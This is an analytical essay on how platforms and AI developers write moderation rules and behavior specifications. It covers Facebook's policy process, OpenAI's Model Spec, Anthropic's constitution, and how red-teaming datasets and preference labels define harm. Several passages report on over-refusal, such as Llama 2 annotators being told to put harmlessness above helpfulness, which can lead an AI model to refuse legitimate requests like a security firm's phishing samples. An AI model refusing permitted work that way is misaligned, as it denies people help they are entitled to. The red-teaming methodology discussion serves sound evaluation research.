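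If the issue became a priority, the team would hold a kick-off meeting and assign a coordinator, who would introduce the issue at the Product Policy Forum. About 30 employees at headquarters and some 75 in other offices attended this meeting, from teams including policy, operations and communications. A working group would then plan the research and decide whom to consult. For the Mill Lane post, it might consult journalists' unions, privacy lawyers and free-speech organizations.

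Facebook did most of its consulting in private conversations, usually by video, and generally didn't disclose whom it had talked to, saying that the conversations could be sensitive and that some groups wanted confidentiality. An internal research team also summarized the academic literature. One person told Kettemann that the aim was to find expertise "that will give us a defensible solution".

Over several more meetings, the working group would compare options, hear from other departments and seek comments from senior management. It could propose removing any post that gives a private person's home address next to a threat, but that would miss the Mill Lane post, which contains no explicit threat. It could propose removing addresses next to "menacing language", but that is again a standard, and moderators would disagree about what is menacing. Or it could ban posting private addresses altogether,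 which would be easy to check but would also remove a neighbor's post about a lost dog if it included an address.

The coordinator would rehearse the proposal before the working group and take it back to the Forum, which would weigh the alternatives and adopt one or none. If it adopted a change, staff would settle the wording, write training materials, adapt the software that moderators use and train the reviewers. The new rule would go live in the Community Standards only after these steps. Facebook also published the Forum's minutes and slides, usually after a delay to keep users' data out of them.

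### What the observer heard, and what he didn't

This sequence comes largely from Facebook's own account of its procedure. Kettemann and Schulz compared that account with what Kettemann observed, and the two matched well on consultation. Staff constantly mentioned outside experts and scheduled another meeting when a discussion left something unclear.

Facebook employees chose which experts to consult. They went back to people who had been helpful before and asked them whom else to call, so the group changed less over time. At least one outside group seemed to have trouble following the details of a proposed rule. In one meeting somebody asked, "Was Africa okay with this?" The researchers took "Africa" to mean both the people consulted there and the Facebook employees who dealt with the region, a small number of people to represent a continent.

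Kettemann and Schulz saw no clear references to Facebook's stated values in the working groups, and no formal discussion of trade-offs between them. People talked instead about whether a draft "makes sense" and whether it was "thoughtful". Facebook's paramount stated value is "voice", people's ability to say what they want, which the company may limit for the sake of authenticity, safety, privacy or dignity. Under these values, the Mill Lane post is a conflict between one person's voice and a reporter's safety, privacy and dignity. Authenticity, which is about people misrepresenting who they are, would matter only if the account were fake.

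Timing explains a little of why the team said so little about its values, since Facebook published the expanded list on September 12, 2019, after the week at headquarters. Team members said the list only described how they already worked, and the researchers tend to agree, suggesting that staff had internalized the trade-offs. Some evidence supports this, as employees cited the published values when asked, and one said "We do not want to punish people" for their opinions. But the team would be just as quiet about its values if those values had little influence and it reasoned mainly from its earlier policies, which the researchers also saw it do. The agentic-AI practitioners whom Roberts and Zarrin interviewed rarely argued from a list of values either.

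Consistency and the need to keep rules simple enough not to overload moderators did shape the discussions, though neither is on the list of values. Both would favor a flat ban on addresses over a rule about "menacing language", regardless of what the team thought about the case of the neighbor's dog.

Human rights law was similarly absent from the making of rules. Even employees with a background in human rights didn't cite specific norms, either among themselves or in talks with outside groups. US legal traditions had more influence, especially on free speech and equality. Facebook's documents refer to human rights law in two places. The company says it looks to international human rights standards when deciding whether a post that breaks the rules is newsworthy enough to stay up. Under the charter of the Oversight Board, the outside body Facebook was then setting up to review its decisions,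 members are to consider human rights norms protecting free expression.

The omission has practical consequences. *But Facebook's Not a Country* argues that a single recognized body of law would help companies resist governments that demand too much censorship, and would give users a standard to hold companies to. "Voice" is weaker on both counts, because Facebook wrote the definition and can change it. Human rights lawyers also ask whether a restriction is necessary and whether a milder one would do. Those questions would have been useful for the ban on addresses. The Oversight Board can raise them once it receives a case, but by then the rule exists and software may be enforcing it. Its paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* asks platforms to build human rights considerations into automated tools "early and by design".

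Kettemann also never heard anyone use a commercial argument for or against a change. He and Schulz caution that staff may have absorbed such considerations or discussed them elsewhere, and they didn't study advertising policy in depth. Hoffman, who had left the company before he spoke to Klonick, remembered weighing free speech against user safety, public relations and the effect on advertisers. The two accounts describe different years, so both could be accurate, but it is also easier to talk about money after leaving a company than in front of a visiting researcher.

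### What users get to read

The public version of a rule is often vaguer than the one moderators apply. Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet*, collected the copyright, harmful speech and misleading content policies of the 43 largest platforms that host users' content. Platforms rarely defined explicitly what they meant to moderate, and they often scattered the text over many pages. Users rarely had any recourse after a platform acted against them, except in copyright cases. Copyright is also the only one of the three subjects with detailed law, which suggests that platforms write clear procedures when they are required to.

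Facebook in 2019 was more open than this, since anyone could read the Forum's slides. But under the framework it was testing, proposals that scored low on importance and high on disagreement could go into operational guidance and training materials instead. Changes to those materials can alter which posts Facebook removes without changing the public standard. So some of the subjects people disagreed about most could have been the hardest for outsiders to follow.

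### Meta's changes of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta cut back its moderation. According to Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm, it replaced outside fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta also restricted its automated systems to severe violations and left everyday moderation largely to users, saying that its moderation had suffered from "mission creep". It also dropped some restrictions on what people may say about immigration and gender.

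In Caplan's terms, Meta was an industrial company that became more community-reliant. The change in automation is easy to overlook because a ban can stay in the Community Standards after the software stops looking for violations. The ban then has an effect only when somebody reports a post. Meta didn't need new values to make these changes, because voice was already paramount and the company had never specified how much safety or dignity it would take to outweigh it.

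Contrary Research sees the retreat as an admission that central control of content had become unsustainable for both the moderators and the technology. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, put more weight on politics. They say that trust-and-safety policy had become contested and that both Meta and X reduced enforcement in the name of free speech. Unlike the Hamburg institute in 2019, neither source had an observer in the room, so it is hard to tell how much the policy team's procedure shaped the decision.

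### Rules for a language model to apply

For years, a platform's written policy reached its software only through the labels that annotators gave a classifier's training posts. Automated systems handled context poorly, so, as TSPA notes, policy for machines tended to be much simpler than policy for people. A company can now put the policy itself into a large language model's instructions, along with a post, and ask for a verdict. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, describes how this changes a policy team's work. When a rule changes, someone edits the text instead of relabeling thousands of posts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, is made for this. It reasons about how a developer's written policy applies to a post and returns a decision with an explanation.

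This could in principle undo the move from standards to rules. Facebook needed the four-detail test because thousands of moderators had to agree. A single model could apply "remove credible threats" to every post on the platform, using a page of context on what makes a threat credible. It might well remove the Mill Lane post and leave up the joke about the fries.

Palla and colleagues tested how much a language model's accuracy depends on the way a policy is written. With moderators from a music platform, they assembled 2,115 requests for playlists, labeled by the kind of violation, if any. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the same policy in several versions. One had different punctuation, one used bullet points and sections, and others were shorter, wordier or easier for human annotators to read. The model was most accurate with the version that used bullet points and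 sections and least accurate with the wordy one. The extra length hurt because it was padding. Adding substance, such as more facts and examples, helped on average, though the effect varied between categories.

More troubling, the version with changed punctuation and the concise version were right almost equally often (78.90% and 78.97% of the time) but gave different answers to some of the same requests. Two versions that are each wrong about 21% of the time could in principle disagree on as many as 42% of cases. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would consider them interchangeable, even though the punctuation would affect whether some users' requests went through.

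Models have improved much since GPT-4o-mini, so these scores are a poor guide to how accurate a current system would be. Disagreement over borderline cases may be more persistent, because the policy doesn't determine the answer to them. Prompt edits can also escape oversight. If an engineer turns paragraphs into bullet points, some decisions will change, but a body like the Product Policy Forum would have nothing to vote on because no rule has changed. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy" that records every edit and the reason for it. They concede that documenting every small change would be a burden, and that it is hard to know beforehand which ones matter.

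They also expect the two professions to merge. Policy writers will have to learn how models respond to wording, while engineers who adjust the wording will be making policy, often without training in it. They worry more that companies will come to prefer rules that models handle well, even when those rules fit the purpose less closely. Willner's team did something similar when it wrote rules around what a distant moderator could see in a photo, and the orange hat was the result. The paper presents the preference for rules that suit models as a risk, and gives no example of a company that simplified a policy for this reason.

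Neumann and colleagues doubt that a written prompt can govern a model at all. Models prioritize instructions from the company that built them over those from the platform using them. A platform's rule may therefore be only a request, added to other instructions that the platform doesn't fully control. This applies most clearly to models that a platform rents from another company. A platform that runs an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines controls all the instructions, though not what the model learned in training.

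Their other objection would hold even if a model followed its instructions perfectly. Volunteers who moderate their own community learn from hard cases and revise the rules as its norms shift. If a model takes over the cases, the volunteers lose that experience, and they may start to reword rules just to stop the model from misreading them. They may also keep the prompt secret so that people can't work around it, and then members no longer know which text governs them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, partly because a model can't be held responsible for a mistake. Their argument isn't based on fieldwork. It is strongest for community-reliant platforms, because on industrial platforms the moderators who see the hard cases already have little say in the rules.

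Models can now draft the policy as well. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* presents Deep Policy Research, a system that writes moderation rules and organizes them into sections. Each draft is evaluated by how well another model moderates when given it. On a public set of posts covering five kinds of harmful content, two small models did better with these drafts than with only definitions or a few examples. In several areas, the drafts were competitive with sections written by experts.

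"Better" here means closer agreement with labels that people had already given the posts. This is a fair test of whether a policy is clear and complete, but it doesn't test whether the labels were right. If the annotators had marked the joke about the fries as a threat, a draft that removed it would score higher than one that allowed it.

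## How AI developers write down the behavior they want

A company that trains a language model has to decide what its own product will write, whereas a platform makes rules for what other people post. The company usually has to decide before anyone has made the request. It records its decisions in instructions that tell annotators how to write or compare answers, and in a behavior specification written by staff, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude.

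OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first draft in 2024, includes a request that is hard to write a rule for. A security firm wants phishing emails (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to train software that will catch them. A scammer could ask for the same emails in the same words.

### How the texts enter training

Annotator instructions affect a model only through how annotators apply them. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, describes how this worked for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in 2022. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Engineers split each ranking into pairs that recorded which of two answers ranked higher, so nine answers with no ties produced 36 pairs. They then fitted the scoring model to these pairs, without using the guidelines themselves. An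 annotator who read "harmful" narrowly might have ranked a polished phishing email near the top, which would have nudged the scoring model toward rewarding it.

Feng and colleagues note that researchers and red teamers use the Model Spec as a guide when they work on RLHF, and that models also learn from it directly. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own answers against the written principles, according to Fortune (2026). For example, if Claude drafted a batch of phishing emails for an anonymous user, it might criticize the draft for helping a possible scammer and write a more cautious answer. Training would then push it toward the second answer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to create synthetic training data. With these methods, the wording of the principles partly replaces annotators' judgment.

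OpenAI and Anthropic write for different readers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is mainly for people who need to understand and debate what the model should do, including employees, users and policymakers. Anthropic wants Claude itself to understand the reasons for the behavior it asks for, and thinks it has to explain them. This probably accounts for some of the difference in style between the two companies' documents.

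### What developers have disclosed

Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, audited how much developers had told the public about these choices. His audit, released in August 2025, covered papers, technical reports and model cards for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked the same ten questions about each, including which objectives the developers had chosen, who had chosen them and what should happen when objectives conflict.

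All six families use some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The three terms come from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who picked them partly because they were "simple and memorable". Developers have since stretched harmlessness to cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and truthfulness to cover sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them to please them. But Chalkidis found no developer that had challenged or replaced any of the three.

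OpenAI and Anthropic turned the same words into quite different instructions. OpenAI's researchers doubted that they could measure honesty, because they couldn't tell what a model believes, so they measured whether its statements were true. They replaced harmlessness with narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer-service assistant. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers gave a few examples of what they meant but mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to get more varied data. Anthropic's approach was closer to Facebook's old "Feel bad? Take it down" standard than OpenAI's, which had moved toward rules.

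Both approaches have trouble with the phishing emails. The emails denigrate nobody, so an OpenAI annotator would have had to flag them under a vaguer question about harmful advice. Two of Anthropic's crowdworkers could have followed the instructions and still disagreed about them.

In the early papers, researchers wrote frankly about who chose the objectives. Those at OpenAI said the model reflected "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly their employer's. Those at Anthropic said researchers alone shouldn't decide such questions, and raised the possibility of an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise. Chalkidis found no statement of who had chosen the objectives for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Google named internal safety teams for Gemini, but in connection with reviewing the model, not choosing its objectives. Chalkidis concludes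 that development teams most likely chose on their companies' behalf, which is a reasonable guess but can't be confirmed from the documents.

Except for Anthropic and Alibaba, the developers don't claim that these objectives represent human values in general. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2 described training as bringing the model into "harmony with human values", while its report on Qwen 3 mentions helpfulness, engagement and style. Chalkidis objects that "values" in this literature often means the qualities of a good service, and the Qwen 3 list supports his objection.

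### A conflict settled in one line

Developers have disclosed little about what should happen when the objectives conflict. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Anthropic collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusted the balance afterward. Chalkidis found no ranking for Gemma, Qwen, or OpenAI's models from GPT-4 onward.

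For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta asked the annotators who wrote example answers to "prioritize harmlessness over informativeness and helpfulness" when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. An annotator who got the phishing request would have had to decide whether it was that kind of prompt. If so, Meta's instruction favored a refusal, and the security firm would get no emails; otherwise the instruction didn't apply. It ranks the two values but leaves the annotator to decide when they conflict, which is most of the difficulty. Read literally, it also lets a slight risk of harm outweigh any benefit to the user.

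For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta experimented with the proportions of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpful examples in its training data to balance refusals against safety violations. Engineers can adjust proportions more finely than an order of priority, but someone still has to decide how many needless refusals to accept in order to prevent one violation.

Chalkidis's overall impression is that harmlessness takes priority across all the models, though he found no developer that discussed the subject at length. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT show that harmlessness didn't take priority at every stage of training.

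Developers also disclose less in these documents with each generation of models. OpenAI's 2022 paper is the only source in the audit that provides its full annotator guidelines. Reports on newer models mostly cover test results and new capabilities. Chalkidis suspects secrecy is part of the reason, but he also suggests that developers may have had little new to report and that model-generated data were replacing annotators' work. Meta said that models had already generated most of the data it used to refine Llama 3.

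The finding is limited, however, because the sources he lists don't include the Model Spec, which OpenAI had been using since 2024 to explain how it handles conflicts. OpenAI had stopped ranking objectives in its technical reports but was publishing a more detailed ranking in the Model Spec.

### The phishing request under two specifications

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, and it bases its guidance on five values, which are care, human agency, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and being faithful to what people intend. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that few people would disagree with any of these values and that they often conflict. In the phishing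 case, faithfulness to the security firm's intent favors writing the emails, while harm minimization favors caution.

OpenAI handles such conflicts with a "chain of command", which gives each rule and instruction a level of authority. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, so the company's explanation from March 2026 is still a good guide. On a plain reading, the levels would apply to the phishing request like this:

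| Level | Who can change it | In the phishing request |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, mostly prohibitions | Only OpenAI | The model must not help with an actual fraud |
| Defaults such as truthfulness | A developer or user who explicitly asks | The emails can contain false statements, because the firm has asked for fakes |
| Defaults such as tone | A developer or user, even by implication | The emails can sound like an urgent notice from a bank |

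The rule against helping with fraud is fixed, but whether it applies depends on who is asking, which the model has no way to observe. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October revision added a section on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Under another section, the model should assume best intentions. In OpenAI's example, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify the business ethically.

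A developer can make the benign reading more likely. If the security firm builds its own tool on OpenAI's model, it can state in the tool's standing instructions that the emails will train a filter. But a developer can't authorize fraud, and a scammer could write the same statement. The chain of command doesn't determine whether the statement is true, so the model has to judge how believable it is.

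Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company reserves absolute rules, which it calls "hard constraints", for especially high-stakes behavior. Fortune gives the example of never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. No operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) or user can lift a hard constraint. Ordinary phishing emails are much less dangerous, so Claude would presumably use its judgment about them, considering any explanation from the operator or user.

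The legal scholar Yuval Shany finds many broad principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but also definitions, worked examples, ranked priorities and a distinction between strong and weak duties (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). These details would give Claude some help when it has to make a judgment. Shany also points out that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators, which he thinks a company might be uncomfortable discussing in public.

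InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic also gives Claude more specific instructions for sensitive areas, including cybersecurity, as long as they don't conflict with the constitution. Any decision Anthropic has made about phishing emails is probably in those instructions. Someone who reads only the constitution could learn how Claude should think about a request for one without learning what Claude will do.

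Both companies therefore leave the hardest part of this request to the model, but they disagree about what should guide it. Anthropic argues that a model will sometimes apply rules badly if it follows them rigidly, but can apply a principle in new situations if it understands the reasons for it. OpenAI replies that intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, it says, the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate what it should refuse.

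Each company accepts part of the other's case. Anthropic agrees that rules can make behavior more predictable, transparent and testable, and OpenAI doesn't expect to reduce everything that matters to explicit rules. Anthropic's argument seems stronger for deciding how to answer the phishing request, since nobody could list every sign that distinguishes a security firm from a scammer, but OpenAI's seems stronger when a security firm that Claude or GPT has turned away wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake.

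Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic has, if anything, widened, although OpenAI's October announcement emphasizes values and good judgment, which could suggest that the two companies are converging. He still sees OpenAI's text as focused on principles for action and Anthropic's on character and virtue. The new Spec also limits how a model should use its judgment. A model may warn a user who is about to send an angry email that he might regret it, but it shouldn't let its prediction of regret replace the user's decision.

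A value's level in the hierarchy can matter more than whether it is on the list. In October, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the top level, which nobody outside the company can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. He also objects to how OpenAI cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious. The company described the cuts as retiring style guidance, but he doesn't think love of humanity is a matter of style.

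His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several principles would support, so a reader or a model can't learn from them what to do when principles conflict. OpenAI had said in March that good examples are close to a difficult boundary, as the phishing request is.

### Who writes the specifications

According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Much of the writing is "translation", which means making existing work on safety and policy simpler and more consistent. Changes usually start with public feedback, problems that staff notice in testing, new safety policies or new products. The company says real consensus is often possible once people write down a trade-off precisely enough to see where they disagree.

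OpenAI's Model Spec usually describes behavior that OpenAI expects from its models within the next three months, so a current model may not yet follow it. Training can also teach a model something the Spec forbids, or fail to cover an unusual situation. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios to track these gaps.

Developers include some instructions for practical reasons. They told earlier models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, because the models did better that way. Newer models learn to do this in training. A line in a specification may therefore express a value or compensate for a model's weakness, and a reader can't always tell which.

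A few staff members have described the work themselves. In 2025, Laurentia Romaniuk of OpenAI's model behavior team said in a press report carried by techyes that the company wanted to "bring these internal discussions to the public". Her colleague Joanne Jang said that they had expected some of the content to be "spicy", and worried that few people would have time for the nuances of such a long document. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026) records a talk at Yale Law School. Carlsmith had helped write Claude's constitution, but he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

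Company documents and press interviews are weaker evidence than independent fieldwork, because the people describing the process choose what to include. Kettemann could compare Facebook's account of its rulemaking with the meetings he sat in on. OpenAI may be right that its staff often reach consensus, but an observer could check how many of them had changed their minds rather than just stopped objecting.

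### Drafting with clinicians and lawyers

OpenAI's mental-health workshops in early 2024 are an exception, because outside researchers helped to run them and took notes. Feng and colleagues report that all nine clinicians worked in the United States and eight had doctorates in clinical psychology. They met in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. In the earlier weeks they mostly sorted examples of users' questions into categories and debated when to combine or split categories. Later they reviewed proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet, suggested changes, merged similar rules and voted. OpenAI's researchers or their collaborators set each agenda, so the clinicians had more influence over the rules than over what the workshops covered.

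The clinicians wanted to see how a model would apply their rules, so Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad, a shared editor with a language model attached. A group drafts a policy together, and each member can use a private sidebar to test how a model following the current draft would answer a particular user, then bring the result back to the group. Feng and colleagues borrowed the approach from software design, where designers try out rough versions of a product before anyone builds it.

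Suppose a group writes that the model should encourage anyone in distress to see a professional. One clinician tries the draft on a student who can't sleep before an exam, and the model only recommends a therapist. The group could then define distress more narrowly, or tell the model to ask how long the problem has lasted.

The researchers tried PolicyPad with eight groups totaling 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law. Compared with a baseline, the tool led to policies with more content not found in existing ones, including the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. The additions included more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert, and instructions to ask for key information early in a conversation. Testing could easily prompt both. For example, a lawyer who watches a model advise a tenant without asking where she lives will see that the draft should tell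 the model to ask.

But the researchers compared whole tools, so easier collaboration may explain as much of the gain as testing does. Novelty is also an uncertain measure of quality, since a rule may be missing from the Model Spec because nobody at OpenAI thought of it or because someone considered and rejected it.

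## How harm gets defined in datasets and labels

To measure how often a model breaks a rule against harmful answers, people have to collect requests that might lead it to break the rule and judge its answers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, by Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with 22 people who make or reuse datasets of red-teaming prompts. Two of them said it was hard to judge whether a model violates copyright when it supplies the full lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song at a user's request, and therefore whether to record a failure.

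The researchers found candidates through public repositories and invited 76 people, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, GitHub stars and citations. All 22 who accepted had a background in computer science. Fifteen were doctoral students and one was still in high school. Twelve had built their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The study is therefore good evidence about public datasets, mostly academic ones, but weak evidence about the private tests that companies run before a release.

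It also relies on what people said, although the interviewers first read participants' papers and dataset descriptions so they could ask about specific decisions. Some of the interviews probably date from around 2024, because one participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

### Choosing the categories

Someone who builds a dataset from scratch has to decide which kinds of harm to include. One team making a dataset about stigmas, traits for which people look down on others, collected them by asking people and reading papers. It kept only the ones that seemed reasonable to its own members and to people who live in the United States. The participant who described this works in Israel. A filter like this removes implausible entries, but it can also remove stigmas that cause suffering in places the team doesn't know well. A model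 tested on the dataset could then insult people for those traits and still pass.

People who collect conversations with a model have to choose categories too, though they can do so after collecting them. One participant, who ran test sessions in Spanish and Basque, set 22 categories before starting. Another gathered users' conversations and then grouped them into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that a list made in advance can miss unexpected harms, while grouping afterward depends heavily on who does the sorting.

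Participants who used existing datasets mostly adopted their categories of harm. One participant used BeaverTails, a public set of questions in 14 harm categories, and so tested for those 14 kinds of harm. The researchers found that participants rarely challenged such definitions after adopting them.

This habit extends well beyond the 22 participants. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from academic venues. Fifty-three reused an existing list of risks, and four proposed a new one. Only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none and 18 left the definition to the software that evaluated the answers.

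Researchers who adopt an existing list of harms can easily overlook what it omits. OpenAI's Moderation tool, a classifier that one interview participant used to pick out prompts, has no category for misinformation. Wan and colleagues ran the tool on 1,040 model answers, 48 of which the first author had judged harmful by hand. It missed 35 of the 48, and 23 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. A researcher who relies on this tool in effect treats fake news as harmless, probably without having considered whether it is.

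### Collecting the examples

The number of examples in each category affects how much that category counts toward the overall result. One participant used mostly prompts about illegal activity, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", and fewer about fake celebrity news. If a test has 80 prompts about crime and 20 about fake news, and the researcher reports a single failure rate, crime counts four times as much. This participant had ranked the harms, partly by how easy they are to recognize. Some practitioners Varanasi and Goyal interviewed similarly put off values that had no benchmark.

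The size of a category can also mislead. A participant who looked closely at BeaverTails found more than 100 harmful actions in it, but most of the sentences reworded the same few. A model that has learned to refuse one wording will probably refuse the others, so its score will look better than it should.

Participants rarely chose examples with a particular group of users in mind, such as teenagers or older people. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single requests and answers. A companion chatbot that uses emotional pressure for weeks to keep a lonely teenager talking would pass most of these tests, because no single message looks harmful.

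These are choices that people remembered and were willing to describe. The best source on choices as people make them is older and concerns a harmless subject. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes fieldwork in a European computer science laboratory from November 2013 to December 2015. Jaton sat in on the meetings of three researchers who were developing software to find the parts of a photograph that attract attention. They needed a "ground truth", the engineers' name for a set of examples together with the answers the software should give.

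At a cafeteria meeting, a researcher objected to a basketball photo because he recognized some of the players. He said people would be more likely to mark a face they knew, so the group decided to avoid famous people. The group gathered 800 photos, mostly from Flickr, and made sure 632 of them contained human faces because it saw including faces as its main contribution to the field. An interviewer asking about the dataset a year later would probably have heard about the faces but not about the objection to the basketball photo.

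The examples in preference data depend largely on what people happened to ask. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and sorted 6,501 examples by the value each expressed. About 37% were about seeking information for a specific purpose and 31% were about knowledge for its own sake, while justice and rights accounted for 3%. Obi and colleagues worry that such data neglects values that matter to society. But the audit included both the answers that annotators chose and those they rejected, so the percentages reflect the topics of the conversations more than the annotators' preferences.

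### Applying the labels

Once someone has settled the categories and examples, annotators decide which label fits each example. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports fieldwork from June and July 2019 at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that label images for clients. The researchers conducted 24 interviews in total, including some with managers at larger labeling firms and staff at a Berlin company that buys labeled images. The annotators were labeling cars and faces, not harmful text, but this is one of the few studies in which researchers watched annotators work.

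One client of the Sofia company was developing face recognition for mobile phones and wanted every face labeled by sex, age group and ethnicity. It allowed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". About 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, so most of them would have had trouble finding a label for their own faces. Yet Ali, who managed the project, told the researcher that the work was easy and that no annotator had asked him a question about it. The founder said that if a doubt came up, the company would ask the client and usually do what the client said. An intern thought clients would prefer a contractor that "doesn't ask too many questions".

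Miceli and colleagues conclude that the annotators had come to see the client's categories as natural. That may be right, but many of the people interviewed in Sofia spoke limited English and gave simplified answers. They were also paid per picture, often with tight deadlines. When Ali said the labels were easy, he may have meant only that he knew what the client would accept. Whether or not the annotators saw the categories as natural, the client's seven ethnicities ended up in the data.

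In Buenos Aires, the researchers observed a team whose client had left the categories open. The client, a large company, was trying out several contractors and had asked each to count and classify the vehicles in footage of a gas station. The team debated whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need their own category. Even with this freedom, the quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". A reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong. Annotators, who earned the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, seldom settled questions among themselves. Questions went first to a reviewer, then to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client.

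Some recent projects try to prevent this kind of guessing. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset produced in two rounds in 2025 by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour. Their instructions included "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value," which is the opposite of what the quality analyst in Buenos Aires did.

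The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether paid annotators follow the preferences they are told to apply or their own values. It also points out that outsiders can read OpenAI's Model Spec but don't know how the company applies it when collecting data. Even a broad sample of annotators can contribute unevenly. In the five-country project, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

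For red-teaming data, the person who applies the labels is often the researcher or a colleague. In the interview study, eight of the 22 participants had people check at least some of the results. Several used students or collaborators, and most of the 22 reported no particular criteria for choosing the people who checked. Yet some labeling decisions were difficult. A foreign researcher in South Korea couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another participant wondered how to label an answer to a question about bombs when its instructions were fictional and wouldn't work.

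None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although a few had done so on other projects. One said that it takes a professional to judge whether an answer about poison gas is accurate. Judging the song lyrics similarly takes someone who knows copyright law. Companies with lawyers and chemists on staff may do better, but the study had only three industry participants, too few to show whether they do.

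Wan and colleagues wrote down their criterion for harm. For requests about weapons or hacking, they counted an answer as harmful if it provided steps, even steps that wouldn't work. They counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes. Other researchers might reasonably draw the line elsewhere, but they can see from the written criterion exactly what they disagree with. However, only one person applied the criterion, and the researchers report that this person could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

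### When annotators disagree

*Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement rates of 63% to 77% in several well-known RLHF studies. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Dataset makers therefore need some way to handle disagreement, and many remove it from the data.

The laboratory that Jaton studied was reacting to an earlier dataset made this way. In 2007, Liu and colleagues wanted to train software to find the most eye-catching object in a photo. From 130,099 photos, they picked 20,840 that they judged to contain only one such object. Three people then drew a rectangle around the object in each photo. Liu and colleagues kept the photos in which the three rectangles had more than 80% of their pixels in common, which left about 13,000. Earlier researchers had struggled to test such software because people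 disagree about what catches the eye, and Liu and colleagues solved this problem by removing the photos on which people disagreed.

Makers of preference data use similar rules. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators scored each pair of answers. The researchers averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped the pair if even those three scores were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

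Suppose five annotators compare two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and their scores are −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. If the dataset records the average of the three closest scores, the result is 2.3, a clear preference for the second answer. The average of all five is 0.4, nearly a tie. Discarding outliers makes sense for computer code, where an outlier may have missed a bug. But when the question is whether a joke demeans a minority, the two annotators whose scores are discarded may be the only ones who belong to that minority.

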